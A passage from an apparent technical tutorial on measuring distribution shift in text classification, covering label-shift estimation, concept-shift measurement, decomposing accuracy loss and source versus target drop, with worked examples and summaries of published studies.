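Real texts often contain shortcuts that have the same effect. If every target text ends with the same signature line, a classifier can identify target texts from that line alone, even if the two corpora are otherwise very similar.

Chance also becomes a serious problem when distances are close to the maximum. On 1,000 unseen texts, error rates of 0.010 and 0.005 mean ten mistakes and five, which give distances of 1.96 and 1.98. Another sample could easily reverse their order.

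In practice, values can come close to this limit. Elsahar and Gallé trained domain classifiers for 506 source-target pairs, made from 21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDb. On their plot, 1 − 2e runs from about 0.65 to 1.00, so all the differences between pairs fall within roughly the top third of the scale. Even the most similar pairs had a classification error of no more than about 0.18.

A weaker domain classifier, such as a linear model on word counts, is less likely to reach maximum accuracy, but it misses differences in word order. Wasserstein distance has no upper limit, so it can keep growing after the two corpora's embeddings stop overlapping, but it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Cutting every text to the same short length also makes the corpora harder to tell apart and prevents the classifier from using length as a clue.

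## Measuring label shift

When the target texts are labelled, the size of a label shift is the total variation distance between source and target class shares, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Unlike the domain classifiers and embedding distances of the previous section, this measure uses the task's labels. In the worked example, where the share of positives falls from 0.60 to 0.30, the distance is 0.30. Some papers leave out the factor of one half, which doubles the values. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses the full sum this way to score estimates of class shares.

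A small random sample of labelled target texts is often enough to measure label shift. If 30 per cent of target reviews are positive, the positive share in a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

For rare classes, the ratio of target share to source share is more informative than the difference. If toxic comments rise from 1 to 3 per cent of all comments on a forum, the distance is only 0.02, but moderators have three times as many to remove. In the worked example, the ratios are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for positive reviews and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for negative ones.

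### Estimating class shares from predictions

When the target data has no labels, the classifier's own predictions provide some evidence of label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. In its training data, 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease, but one January it flags 5 per cent. The patient population has evidently changed, but the true rate may not be 5 per cent, because the model makes mistakes.

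Their method corrects the predicted share for those mistakes. With two classes it needs two rates, which a researcher measures on labelled source texts that the classifier has not seen:

- The true positive rate is the share of positive texts that the classifier labels positive, 0.40/0.60 = 2/3 in the worked example.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative texts that it labels positive, 0.10/0.40 = 0.25.

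The classifier's output depends only on the text. If p(x|y) is the same in source and target, the classifier therefore makes the same mistakes equally often within each class, and both rates carry over to the target. When the true share of positives in the target is s, it follows that

predicted share = true positive rate × s + false positive rate × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (predicted share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

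After the label shift, the classifier labels 37.5 per cent of reviews positive. The formula gives (0.375 − 0.25) / (0.667 − 0.25) = 0.30, which is the true share of positive reviews.

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its two rates differ. The source must also contain every class that occurs in the target. For k classes, the same reasoning gives k linear equations, C w = predicted shares. C is the confusion matrix, and its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source text is predicted to be class i and belongs to class j. The vector w contains each class's ratio of target share to source share. In the worked example, the solution is again 0.5 and 1.75.

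Lipton and colleagues tested the method on images. They acknowledge that epidemiologists used a similar estimator in 1966. González and colleagues call the two-class version adjusted classify-and-count.

### How precise the estimate is

The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so it magnifies chance variation in the predicted share. With 500 target reviews, a predicted share of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.022. Dividing by 0.417 raises this to 0.052, about the same as the standard error from hand-labelling 78 reviews. For a classifier with rates of 0.95 and 0.05, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 0.023. Both corrected standard errors assume that the two rates are known exactly.

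Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples, the squared error of the estimated ratios is, with high probability, at most

(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes. In the worked example σ is about 0.195, while a perfect classifier would have 0.40. The term ‖w‖² is large when a class that is rare in the source becomes common in the target. They therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when nobody knows what the target shares will be.

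### What the formula gives under other types of shift

The next table gives the formula's estimate for all three shifts in the worked example, along with the uncorrected predicted share and the average of the source probabilities p(y=1|x) over the target texts.

| Share of positives | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Predicted share, uncorrected | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
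| Confusion-matrix estimate | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| Average of source probabilities | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Under the covariate shift, the estimate is −0.12, which is impossible because a share cannot be negative. The word has become rarer in both positive and negative reviews, so the true positive rate has fallen from 0.667 to 0.333 and the false positive rate from 0.25 to 0.077. The formula still uses the old rates. With the new ones it would give 0.48, but measuring them requires target labels. Averaging the source probabilities gives the right answer here because p(y|x) has not changed, but this method fails under the label shift, which does change p(y|x).

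Under the concept shift, the predicted share is 0.50, the same as in the source. The formula therefore gives the source's share of 0.60 and shows no shift, although the true share has halved.

When the estimate is impossible, the user can at least tell that something is wrong. Under pure label shift, the predicted share must lie between the false and true positive rates, here 0.25 and 0.667, and 0.20 does not. A milder covariate shift can produce an estimate that is plausible but wrong. If the word appears in 37.5 per cent of reviews because of a covariate shift, the true share of positives is 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.55, but the formula gives 0.30, as it does under the label shift. The estimated size is meaningful only if the assumed type of shift is right, so the type has to be established first.

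Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check. The researcher weights each source text by the estimated ratio for its class, then compares the weighted source with the target texts, for example by maximum mean discrepancy. Under label shift, the two should match apart from chance differences. If the only feature is whether a word appears, the check cannot detect the milder covariate shift, because the weights always reproduce the word's frequency in the target. Real texts have many more features, and if the label shift assumption is wrong, some of them will usually fail to match. Strict concept shift always passes the check, because the distribution of texts stays the same and the estimated ratios are all 1.

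They also recommend the correction among the first things to try even when the label-shift assumption does not hold. The worked example is a reason for more caution. Under the covariate shift, the correction raises the error from 0.28 to 0.60, or to 0.48 if the user replaces the negative estimate with zero. Under the concept shift, it raises the error from 0.20 to 0.30.

### Scores that move with the class balance

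The same label shift can look harmless or damaging, depending on the score. Accuracy is an average of the classifier's success rates on the two classes, weighted by their shares:

accuracy = s × true positive rate + (1 − s) × true negative rate

In the example, the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate, is 0.75. Accuracy moves towards this value as negative reviews become more common.

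F1 for the positive class combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, another name for the true positive rate. It is their harmonic mean, which for a true share s works out as

F1 = 2 × s × true positive rate / (s + predicted share)

When positives become rarer, the classifier finds the same fraction of them, but false positives from the growing negative class make up more of its positive predictions. Precision therefore falls, and F1 falls with it. The last column below shows a further label shift, to only 5 per cent positive reviews.

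| | Source, s = 0.60 | Label shift, s = 0.30 | Stronger label shift, s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.746 |
| Accuracy of always choosing the commoner class | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Precision, positive class | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.123 |
| F1, positive class | 0.727 | 0.593 | 0.208 |
| F1, negative class | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.849 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.528 |
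| Recall (true positive rate) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| True negative rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 |

Between the source and the first label shift, accuracy rises by 0.025 while F1 for the positive class falls by 0.134. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, hardly changes because F1 for the negative class rises about as much as F1 for the positive class falls. Under the stronger shift, macro-F1 falls sharply, so it depends on the class balance even though it gives both classes equal weight.

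The scores in the last three rows stay constant because each depends only on the classifier's outputs within each class. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates. The AUC also stays constant when it measures how often a random positive text receives a higher score than a random negative one. Measured values still vary by chance, especially for a rare class. If 5 per cent of 500 reviews are positive, recall is calculated from only 25 texts.

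If these within-class scores change by more than chance would explain, p(x|y) has changed and the shift is not a pure label shift. In the worked example, covariate shift lowers balanced accuracy from 0.708 to 0.628.

### Experiments on text

The Amazon experiments by González and colleagues compare these estimators on real reviews, though with word counts and logistic regression. They also include a method called SLD after its inventors, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It begins with the classifier's probabilities and the source class shares, then repeats two steps until the result settles:

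1. Average the probabilities over the target texts to get new class shares.
2. Multiply each text's original probability for each class by the ratio of the new share to the source share, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

For the label shift in the worked example, the estimate starts at 0.55, falls to 0.51 in the next round and eventually reaches 0.30. Like the confusion-matrix method, SLD assumes that p(x|y) stays the same, but it uses the full probabilities rather than only the predicted labels.

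The table gives the mean absolute error in the estimated share of positives under label shift, averaged over increases and decreases of the same size.

| Change in share of positives | Classify-and-count | Average of probabilities | Confusion matrix | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.111 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.074 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
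| 0.8 | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.085 | 0.040 |

The confusion-matrix method occasionally makes very large errors. González and colleagues trace these to training sets in which one class makes up only 2 per cent of the examples, so that the true or false positive rate is estimated from very few examples. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the denominator of the formula was below 0.05. They write that without such cases the method would do about as well as its closest competitors.

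The ranking reverses under pure covariate shift. In this comparison, the training reviews were all about electronics and the test reviews were all about books, but half of each were positive, so there was no label shift. SLD's estimate of the positive share was still off by 0.200 on average, or 20 percentage points. The average error was 0.147 for the confusion-matrix method, 0.107 for classify-and-count and 0.065 for the average of probabilities.

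Corrections can still work when the change of subject is smaller. When the share of positives fell from 50 to 25 per cent and the proportion of books also changed by half, SLD's error was about 0.024, compared with 0.070 to 0.097 for classify-and-count. Correcting for label shift therefore seems worthwhile when the class shares change a lot and the texts within each class change moderately.

Shared tasks have also compared these methods. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) reports that a 2016 task on sentiment in tweets was the first to include estimating class shares, but only as a subtask. LeQua 2022 was the first devoted to it. It had tasks with two classes and tasks with many, and organisers supplied the texts both as raw documents and as vectors (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, *A concise overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022*, 2022). SLD performed best, according to González and colleagues. The 2024 edition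 had three tasks with label shift and one with covariate shift, and organisers supplied only vectors (Esuli, Moreo Fernandez and colleagues, *An overview of LeQua 2024*, 2024). Its results therefore compare ways of estimating shares from a fixed representation, and don't measure how well a team could do by fine-tuning its own language model.

RLSbench, by Garg and colleagues, tests models, including a pretrained language model, under "relaxed" label shift, in which p(y) changes freely and p(x|y) also changes somewhat. They built 560 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, tables and text. The source keeps its original class shares. For the target, they keep one version with the original shares and create others at four levels of severity. They draw the new shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random shares that add up to one.

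The only text dataset is CivilComments, and the classifier is DistilBERT. Some targets are held-out comments from the source's own articles, which gives a pure label shift. Others are comments from two other sets of articles. The researchers estimate the target shares with a regularised version of the confusion-matrix method, then multiply the classifier's probability for each class by its estimated share and rescale. Across all the class shares they tried, this raised average accuracy from 86.8 to 89.1 per cent.

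More complex methods that also train on unlabelled target comments reached 86.6 to 87.4 per cent accuracy without the re-weighting and 88.8 to 89.3 per cent with it. Almost all the improvement came from adjusting for the class shares. These methods did not estimate the shares better on text either, although they did on images and tables. When the class shares changed little or not at all, re-weighting had no significant effect on their accuracy.

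The gain of 2.3 points does not measure how accurate the estimated shares were. Re-weighting changes a prediction only when it moves a probability across the decision threshold, so a rough estimate can produce the same predictions as an exact one, and even an exact one can leave them all unchanged. In the worked example's label shift, the exact shares lower the probability that a review with the word is positive from 0.80 to 0.533, which is still above one half, so every prediction stays the same. The predictions would change only if the share of positives fell below about 0.27 or rose above about 0.69.

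## Measuring concept shift and dividing an accuracy loss between causes

Researchers can estimate label shift from unlabelled target texts, but strict concept shift leaves p(x), the distribution of the texts, unchanged, so measuring it requires labels from the target. Adapting a model to it also requires labels. González and colleagues write that a model has to learn about such changes later, possibly from new labelled examples.

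### Labelling the same texts twice

The most direct way to measure concept shift is to label the same texts under both the source's scheme and the target's, and count the labels that differ. Because the texts are the same, they cannot account for the difference. If 20 per cent of 1,000 texts change label, the standard error of that percentage is about 1.3 percentage points.

A moved star-rating cut-off needs no new annotation, because the stars determine the label under either rule. González and colleagues give the share of each rating among 7.8 million book reviews and 1.9 million electronics reviews on Amazon. From these shares one can work out how many labels each move would change:

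| Reviews that change label | Books | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars (cut-off moves from 1.5 to 2.5) | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| Three stars (2.5 to 3.5) | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Four stars (3.5 to 4.5) | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| Two to four stars (1.5 to 4.5) | 32.5% | 35.0% |

The effect on accuracy depends on which texts change label. With two classes, relabelling turns every correct prediction on those texts into a mistake, and vice versa. If a share c of texts changes label, and the classifier was right on a fraction r of them, accuracy changes by c(1 − 2r). If a classifier was right on 90 per cent of four-star book reviews, and these made up 16 per cent of all texts, relabelling them would lower accuracy by 0.16 × 0.8, or 12.8 points. If it was right on only 60 per cent of three-star reviews, relabelling those would lower accuracy by 1.9 points. A change that affects only borderline texts can therefore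 have little effect on accuracy, even if it affects many of them.

Other causes of concept shift require people to read the texts again:

- **Different definitions.** One forum may treat all swearing as toxic, while another removes only attacks on a person. The same annotators can label a sample of comments under both sets of rules.
- **Different annotators.** Two groups may apply the same rules differently, for example because only one group recognises a term as an insult. Both groups then label the same comments under the same rules.
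- **Words that change meaning.** An annotator who reads "sick" in an old review may take it as praise, though its author meant a complaint. Annotators need the date of each text, and some knowledge of how people used the word then.

If each forum's annotators apply their own forum's rules, the count combines the first two causes. Annotators also disagree when they apply the same rules, so the measurement needs a baseline. If two annotators disagree on 12 per cent of comments under the same rules and 20 per cent under different rules, the change of rules accounts for roughly 8 percentage points of the disagreement.

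### Comparing two trained models

When nobody can relabel the texts, a researcher with enough labelled target data can train one model on the source and another on the target, then measure how often they disagree on the same texts. These texts should be of a kind common in both collections, because a model may answer arbitrarily on a text unlike its training data, and the two models may then disagree even though the labelling is the same. Two models trained on separate halves of the source provide a baseline for chance disagreement.

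In the worked example, whose only feature is whether a review contains a certain word, the ideal models give these results on source texts:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts on which the predicted labels differ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average difference in predicted probability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Net share of texts that change label | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Comparing predicted labels exaggerates the concept shift here, because the target model predicts "negative" for every review with the word, including those that are still positive. Comparing probabilities gives the right size for the concept shift, but it also gives 0.25 under the label shift, where no text would receive a different label. Balancing the classes would remove that difference but create one under the covariate shift, as an earlier section showed. Relabelling gives no difference under either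 of these two shifts.

### Dividing the loss depends on the order

Suppose the covariate shift and the concept shift in the worked example happen together. The share of reviews with the word falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability that such a review is positive falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Accuracy falls from 0.70 in the source to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, a total loss of 0.18.

One way to divide the loss is to make the changes one at a time. Changing the mix of texts first lowers accuracy by 0.06, to 0.64, and changing the labelling then lowers it by another 0.12, to 0.52. Changing the labelling first lowers accuracy by 0.30, to 0.40, and changing the mix of texts then raises it by 0.12, to 0.52. Whether the new mix of texts lowers or raises accuracy therefore depends on the order of the changes.

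The labelling changes only for reviews with the word, on which the classifier's accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 0.6 times the share of such reviews, which is 0.12 if they make up a fifth of the texts and 0.30 if they make up half. The effect of the new texts also changes sign, because reviews with the word become rarer, and these are easier to classify than the others under the old labelling but harder under the new.

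For some decisions, one order is clearly more useful. If a forum is considering a return to its old labelling rules, it would apply them to the new texts, so the relevant figure is the 0.12 loss in accuracy that the new labelling causes on those texts.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) instead averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In the example, the Shapley value is −0.21 for the labelling and +0.03 for the texts.

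The Shapley value still depends on which distributions a researcher treats as separate causes. Zhang and colleagues take these from a causal graph, a user-supplied diagram of which variables influence which. For the label shift in the worked example, dividing the effect between p(x) and p(y|x), with the texts first, gives −0.025 for the texts and +0.05 for the labelling, although the labelling has not changed. If the graph shows the label causing the text, the causes are p(y) and p(x|y), and the whole gain of 0.025 goes to p(y).

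### A shared distribution

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new labelling on a third set of inputs. This shared distribution gives most weight to inputs that are common in both source and target:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p is the source distribution and q the target distribution. The change in accuracy then has three parts:

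1. the change from source inputs to shared inputs, under the source labelling;
2. the change from source labelling to target labelling, on shared inputs;
3. the change from shared inputs to target inputs, under the target labelling.

In the worked example, reviews that contain the word account for 31.7 per cent of the shared distribution, and the three parts are −0.037, −0.190 and +0.047, which again add up to −0.18.

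| Method | Changed texts | Changed labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Texts first | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Labelling first | +0.12 | −0.30 |
| Average of both orders | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Shared distribution | +0.01 | −0.19 |

The shared distribution treats source and target alike, so there is no order to choose, but the choice of shared distribution is still a convention. Cai and colleagues also consider making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which would put the accuracy loss due to the labelling at 0.17 in this example. They report that the choice had little effect on their qualitative conclusions.

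Nobody can draw samples from the shared distribution directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the source and target samples using the probabilities from a domain classifier. When the two samples are the same size, each source example is weighted by the probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. Examples whose origin is hard to guess therefore count most. The method needs labels for both samples, and it works only for scores that average over individual examples, which excludes F1.

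The decomposition also requires overlap. If source and target share no inputs, the two labellings cannot be compared and the decomposition is invalid. The statistical guarantees require the domain classifier's true probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1. Text often comes close to violating this condition, since a strong domain classifier can identify the origin of almost every document. Suppose it gives 1 per cent of source texts a 0.5 probability of coming from the target, and the rest a probability of 0.001. Out of 1,000 source texts, ten would then carry more than four fifths of the total weight, and the estimated accuracy loss from the change in labelling would depend almost entirely on them.

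One solution is to compare embeddings or other features, which overlap more than whole texts do. The second part then measures any change in how labels relate to those features, even if the labelling rules stayed the same. Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education, and applied it in Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70 to 61 per cent. The method attributed about 2.1 points of the loss to changed inputs and 6.3 points to a changed relation between inputs and labels, even though the definition of employment had not changed. Once the model could use education, it reached 70 per cent in Maryland without any training data from there.

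Their second case, on satellite images, shows that the division can also depend on the model. It compares two networks on the same images and labels. The first, with ordinary training, lost 7.4 points between source and target, and the method attributed nearly all of that loss to changed features. The second, trained to make its features look alike in source and target, lost about 7.0 points, and the method attributed 5.3 of those points to a changed relation between features and labels.

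### Testing for affected subgroups

An average can hide a large loss in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, therefore test whether any sizeable subgroup suffers more than a chosen loss. Their framework, called SHIFT, has two stages. The user first sets a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance, for instance 5 per cent of the data and a loss of 5 points. The first stage then tests two null hypotheses:

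- No subgroup of at least that size loses more than the tolerance because of changed inputs (covariate shift).
- No subgroup of at least that size loses more than the tolerance because of a changed relation between inputs and labels. Singh and colleagues call this outcome shift.

The framework changes the inputs first, so for the whole worked example it would attribute a loss of 0.06 to the changed inputs and 0.12 to the changed labelling. But the changed labelling lowers accuracy only on reviews with the word, where the loss is 0.60.

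To find a subgroup, the researchers use part of the data to train models that predict the classifier's loss in source and target. They select the inputs where the predicted increase is too large, then use the remaining data to test whether the group's loss increases by more than the tolerance. They test on separate data because a search through many groups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance.

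If the first stage finds a problem, the second tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain it. For example, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1 per cent accuracy when transferred to another hospital. The second stage identified the number of emergency visits as a possible cause, and the researchers found that this variable had been extracted differently from the two hospitals' data. After they corrected the difference, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant.

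They also apply the first stage to text. A DistilBERT model, fine-tuned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, was 1.3 per cent less accurate on comments that mention women (the target data) than on the rest. With the model's 768-dimensional embeddings as inputs, the test for covariate shift gave a p-value that rounded to 0.00, and the test for outcome shift gave 0.83. The first result is strong evidence that the change in inputs lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in at least one sizeable subgroup, although the average loss was small. Using GPT-4o and a manual review, the researchers found that target comments in the affected subgroup were more often about politics, society, race and identity, which they suggest may explain the loss.

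The p-value of 0.83 means only that the data gave no convincing evidence of a sizeable subgroup losing more than 5 points to outcome shift. It does not show that toxicity labels meant the same thing in both sets of comments, and it is not the probability that they did. The null hypothesis would still be true, however much data was collected, if every subgroup lost 4 points or if a much larger loss was confined to 2 per cent of comments.

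The test can also miss a shift it was designed to find. In one simulation, the relation between inputs and labels changed for 7.8 per cent of the data, and SHIFT detected this in only 56 per cent of the simulated datasets. In a similar simulation with covariate shift, it detected the shift in 94 per cent. The simulations differ from CivilComments in many ways, but they show that the two tests can differ in sensitivity. An interval for the loss due to labelling, or a sample of comments labelled again by the same annotators, would make the result more informative.

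### When a correction leaves out a variable

Without target labels, researchers often assume covariate shift and estimate target performance by reweighting the source data. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) examines what happens when the weights leave out a relevant variable. That variable may lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or it may be in the text but missing from the numerical representation the model uses.

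In the worked example, suppose the word is praise in every mascara review and a complaint in every software review. Mascara reviews make up 80 per cent of the source reviews containing the word, but 20 per cent of the target reviews containing it. The probability that a review with the word is positive then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, even though each review would get the same label as before. The word also becomes rarer, as in the combined shift above. A researcher who can see only the word would use the covariate-shift weights from the first section, 0.4 and 1.6, and estimate a target accuracy of 0.64. The true accuracy is 0.52, so the estimate is 0.12 too high because the correction leaves out the product category.

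Lin and colleagues extend an earlier result from causal inference to limit this error:

|error of the corrected estimate| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

The values below are for the example, with a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ | typical error when predicting the loss from the visible features | 0.447 |
| ν | root mean square of the weights | 1.166 |
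| C_Y | square root of the share of the remaining variation in loss that the omitted variable explains | 0.632 |
| C_D | square root of the relative increase in the mean squared weight when the omitted variable is included | 0.364 |
| ρ | correlation between what the omitted variable adds to the predicted loss and what it adds to the weights | 1 |

The product is 0.12, so the error here equals the bound. An omitted variable causes no error if it is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, which makes C_Y zero. It also causes no error if it does not help distinguish source from target once the visible features are known, which makes C_D zero.

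The user can estimate σ and ν from data on the visible features, but has to choose plausible values for the other three terms because they depend on the omitted variable. In the example, the true product of these three is 0.23. Someone who assumed 0.10 would calculate a worst-case accuracy of 0.59, above the actual 0.52. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the values by comparison with a richer representation of the text, or by removing known features and measuring the effect. Neither approach can reveal the influence of a variable missing from every available representation.

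In their first experiment, they used GPT-4.1's performance on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to estimate its performance on two altered versions. The usual correction overestimated performance on both, and by more on the version that changes the logic of the problems than on the one that changes only surface details such as numbers. Raising the assumed strength of the omitted variables eventually lowered the worst-case estimate to the true result, but finding that point required target labels.

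In the other experiments, Lin and colleagues trained small models to minimise the worst-case loss. For Amazon reviews of musical instruments and office products, they generated artificial labels from ten known word-based features and then hid some of those features from the model. The more the hidden features mattered, the more worst-case training outperformed training with the usual correction. This supports the method when its user knows how much the hidden features matter, which is rare outside a constructed test.

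Lin and colleagues tried a range of values for the product of the three unknown terms on the two datasets with real labels. One was EmoBank, which contains sentences that readers rated for how positive or negative they are. The researchers split it by the feeling the writer intended, which the text only partly reveals, and performance on the target was best at a product of about 0.8. For hate speech, with Reddit comments as the source and comments from the social network Gab as the target, the best value was about 0.06. In both cases, larger values eventually made performance worse because the models were adjusted for shifts more severe than the real one.

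Lin and colleagues conclude that omitted variables matter much less for the hate-speech data, possibly because the Reddit comments came from forums whose users were expected to resemble Gab's. The hate-speech task is their only test of text classification with real labels. They used a linear model on lexicon-based features for this task, so a fine-tuned language model might omit different information and need a different value.

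## Measuring how much performance is lost

A classifier may score lower on the target than on the source because it transfers badly, or because the target is harder for any model. To separate the two, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, add a second reference point: a model trained on the target itself. If S→T is the score of a model trained on S and tested on T, then

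source drop = (S→S) − (S→T)

target drop = (T→T) − (S→T)

in-domain difference = (S→S) − (T→T)

Adding the last two lines cancels T→T and leaves (S→S) − (S→T), so

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference.

The in-domain difference involves no transfer between domains. It is positive when the target is harder than the source, even for a model trained on the target.

In an invented example by Calderon and colleagues, models trained and tested on the same domain score 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C. A model trained on A scores 75 on both B and C. Both source drops are 15, but a model trained on B would have done 5 points better on B, while one trained on C would have done 5 points worse on C. The full example has six shifts:

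| Shift | S→S | T→T | S→T | In-domain difference | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| B to A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| B to C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| C to A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −10 | −5 | 5 |

The signs of the two drops define four scenarios:

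- **Classic** (A to B, B to C): both drops are positive. The model does worse than on its source and worse than a model trained on the target.
- **Observed** (A to C): only the source drop is positive. The score falls, but training on the target would not have helped.
- **Unobserved** (C to A, C to B): only the target drop is positive. The score rises because the target is easier, which hides the fact that a model trained there would do better still.
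- **No challenge** (B to A): both drops are negative.

Calderon and colleagues use mathematics problems to illustrate how target drop can be negative. A model trained on elementary problems may solve the warm-up exercises in a graduate-level set, while a model trained on the graduate set fails to learn even those because the set is too hard.

Across all six shifts, the average source drop and the average target drop are both 2.5, because each domain is the source as often as it is the target. Across the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 and the target drop only 1.7. Studies that test only on difficult targets are therefore almost certain to report large source drops.

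### The two drops under each type of shift

The one-word classifier from the first section gives these values:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source drop | 0.06 | −0.025 | 0.30 |
| In-domain difference | 0.06 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Target drop | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Under the covariate and label shifts, the best rule for the target is still to predict "positive" when the word is present, so retraining does not improve accuracy. Under the concept shift, the best rule is to predict "negative" for every review, which is right 70 per cent of the time instead of 40.

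A target drop can occur without concept shift. If a label shift leaves only 5 per cent of reviews positive, a model trained on the target would label every review negative and reach an accuracy of 0.95, while the source classifier reaches 0.746. The source drop is then −0.046 and the target drop is 0.204. Real models can also have a target drop under covariate shift, because they learn little about kinds of text that are rare in the source.

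The second reference point can matter as much for real models. The Yelp-trained sentiment model lost 9.3 points on SST-2. The target drop accounts for 4.9 of those points, and the other 4.4 reflect SST-2 being harder.

### Drops between natural domains

Calderon and colleagues compiled a benchmark of seven tasks, each with several domains that can serve as source or target. Three tasks involve generating text (questions, summaries and titles). The other four are sentiment classification, natural language inference, aspect-based sentiment and question answering. The sentiment domains are five Amazon categories and airline reviews, and the inference domains are five MNLI genres. Every domain within a task has the same amount of training data, because poor performance caused by a small training set could otherwise be mistaken for a sign that the domain is hard. Class proportions are also the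 same in every domain.

The study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts and 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier. For the large fine-tuned models, the F1 scores on three of the tasks were:

| Task and model | Average in-domain | Average across domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, RoBERTa-large | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 13.92 | 19.82 |
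| Sentiment, DeBERTa-large | 96.21 | 94.10 | 2.11 | 9.60 | 10.25 |
| Inference, RoBERTa-large | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 4.83 | 2.89 |
| Inference, DeBERTa-large | 90.43 | 88.92 | 1.51 | 5.47 | 3.10 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, RoBERTa-large | 73.31 | 49.42 | 23.90 | 35.28 | 32.41 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, DeBERTa-large | 71.98 | 50.19 | 21.80 | 35.54 | 34.49 |

Models that classify whole reviews or sentence pairs typically lose little performance, but a few shifts cause losses many times larger than the average. In aspect-based sentiment, which concerns opinions about particular features such as a laptop's screen or a restaurant's service, the models lost about a third of their score. The features people mention differ greatly between laptops and restaurants, which probably explains part of the loss. The models also had only 2,000 training examples per domain for this task, compared with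 10,000 for sentiment and 50,000 for inference.

In most tasks, more than half of the fine-tuned models' shifts fell into the classic scenario. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. Their evidence is strong for inference, where the in-domain difference accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in source drop, but weaker for sentiment (34 per cent) and aspect-based sentiment (27 per cent). Some of the association follows from the definition of source drop, because the in-domain difference is one of its two parts.

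They recommend reporting both drops and prefer the target drop if only one is available, mainly because it varies less from shift to shift. For inference its standard deviation was 1.29 points, compared with 3.06 for the source drop. They also found that S→T scores follow the target's in-domain score (a correlation of 0.82) and not the source's (−0.28). These two findings are not independent. If source and target are drawn at random from the same set of domains, S→S and T→T have the same variance, and expanding the variances of the two drops gives

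Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 [Cov(T→T, S→T) − Cov(S→S, S→T)].

The source drop therefore varies more exactly when the cross-domain score is more closely tied to the target's difficulty.

### Model size, training data and prompting

Larger models scored higher and usually lost less performance under shift, especially in classification. The average drop for sentiment was 3.46 points with RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and 2.97 with RoBERTa-large (355 million). For inference, the drop was 2.63 points with the base model and 1.48 with the large one.

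More training data from the source domain raised scores within and across domains. In classification, it tended to reduce the worst drops but left the average drop about the same. In summarisation and title writing, the drops grew, which Calderon and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more closely tied to the source domain.

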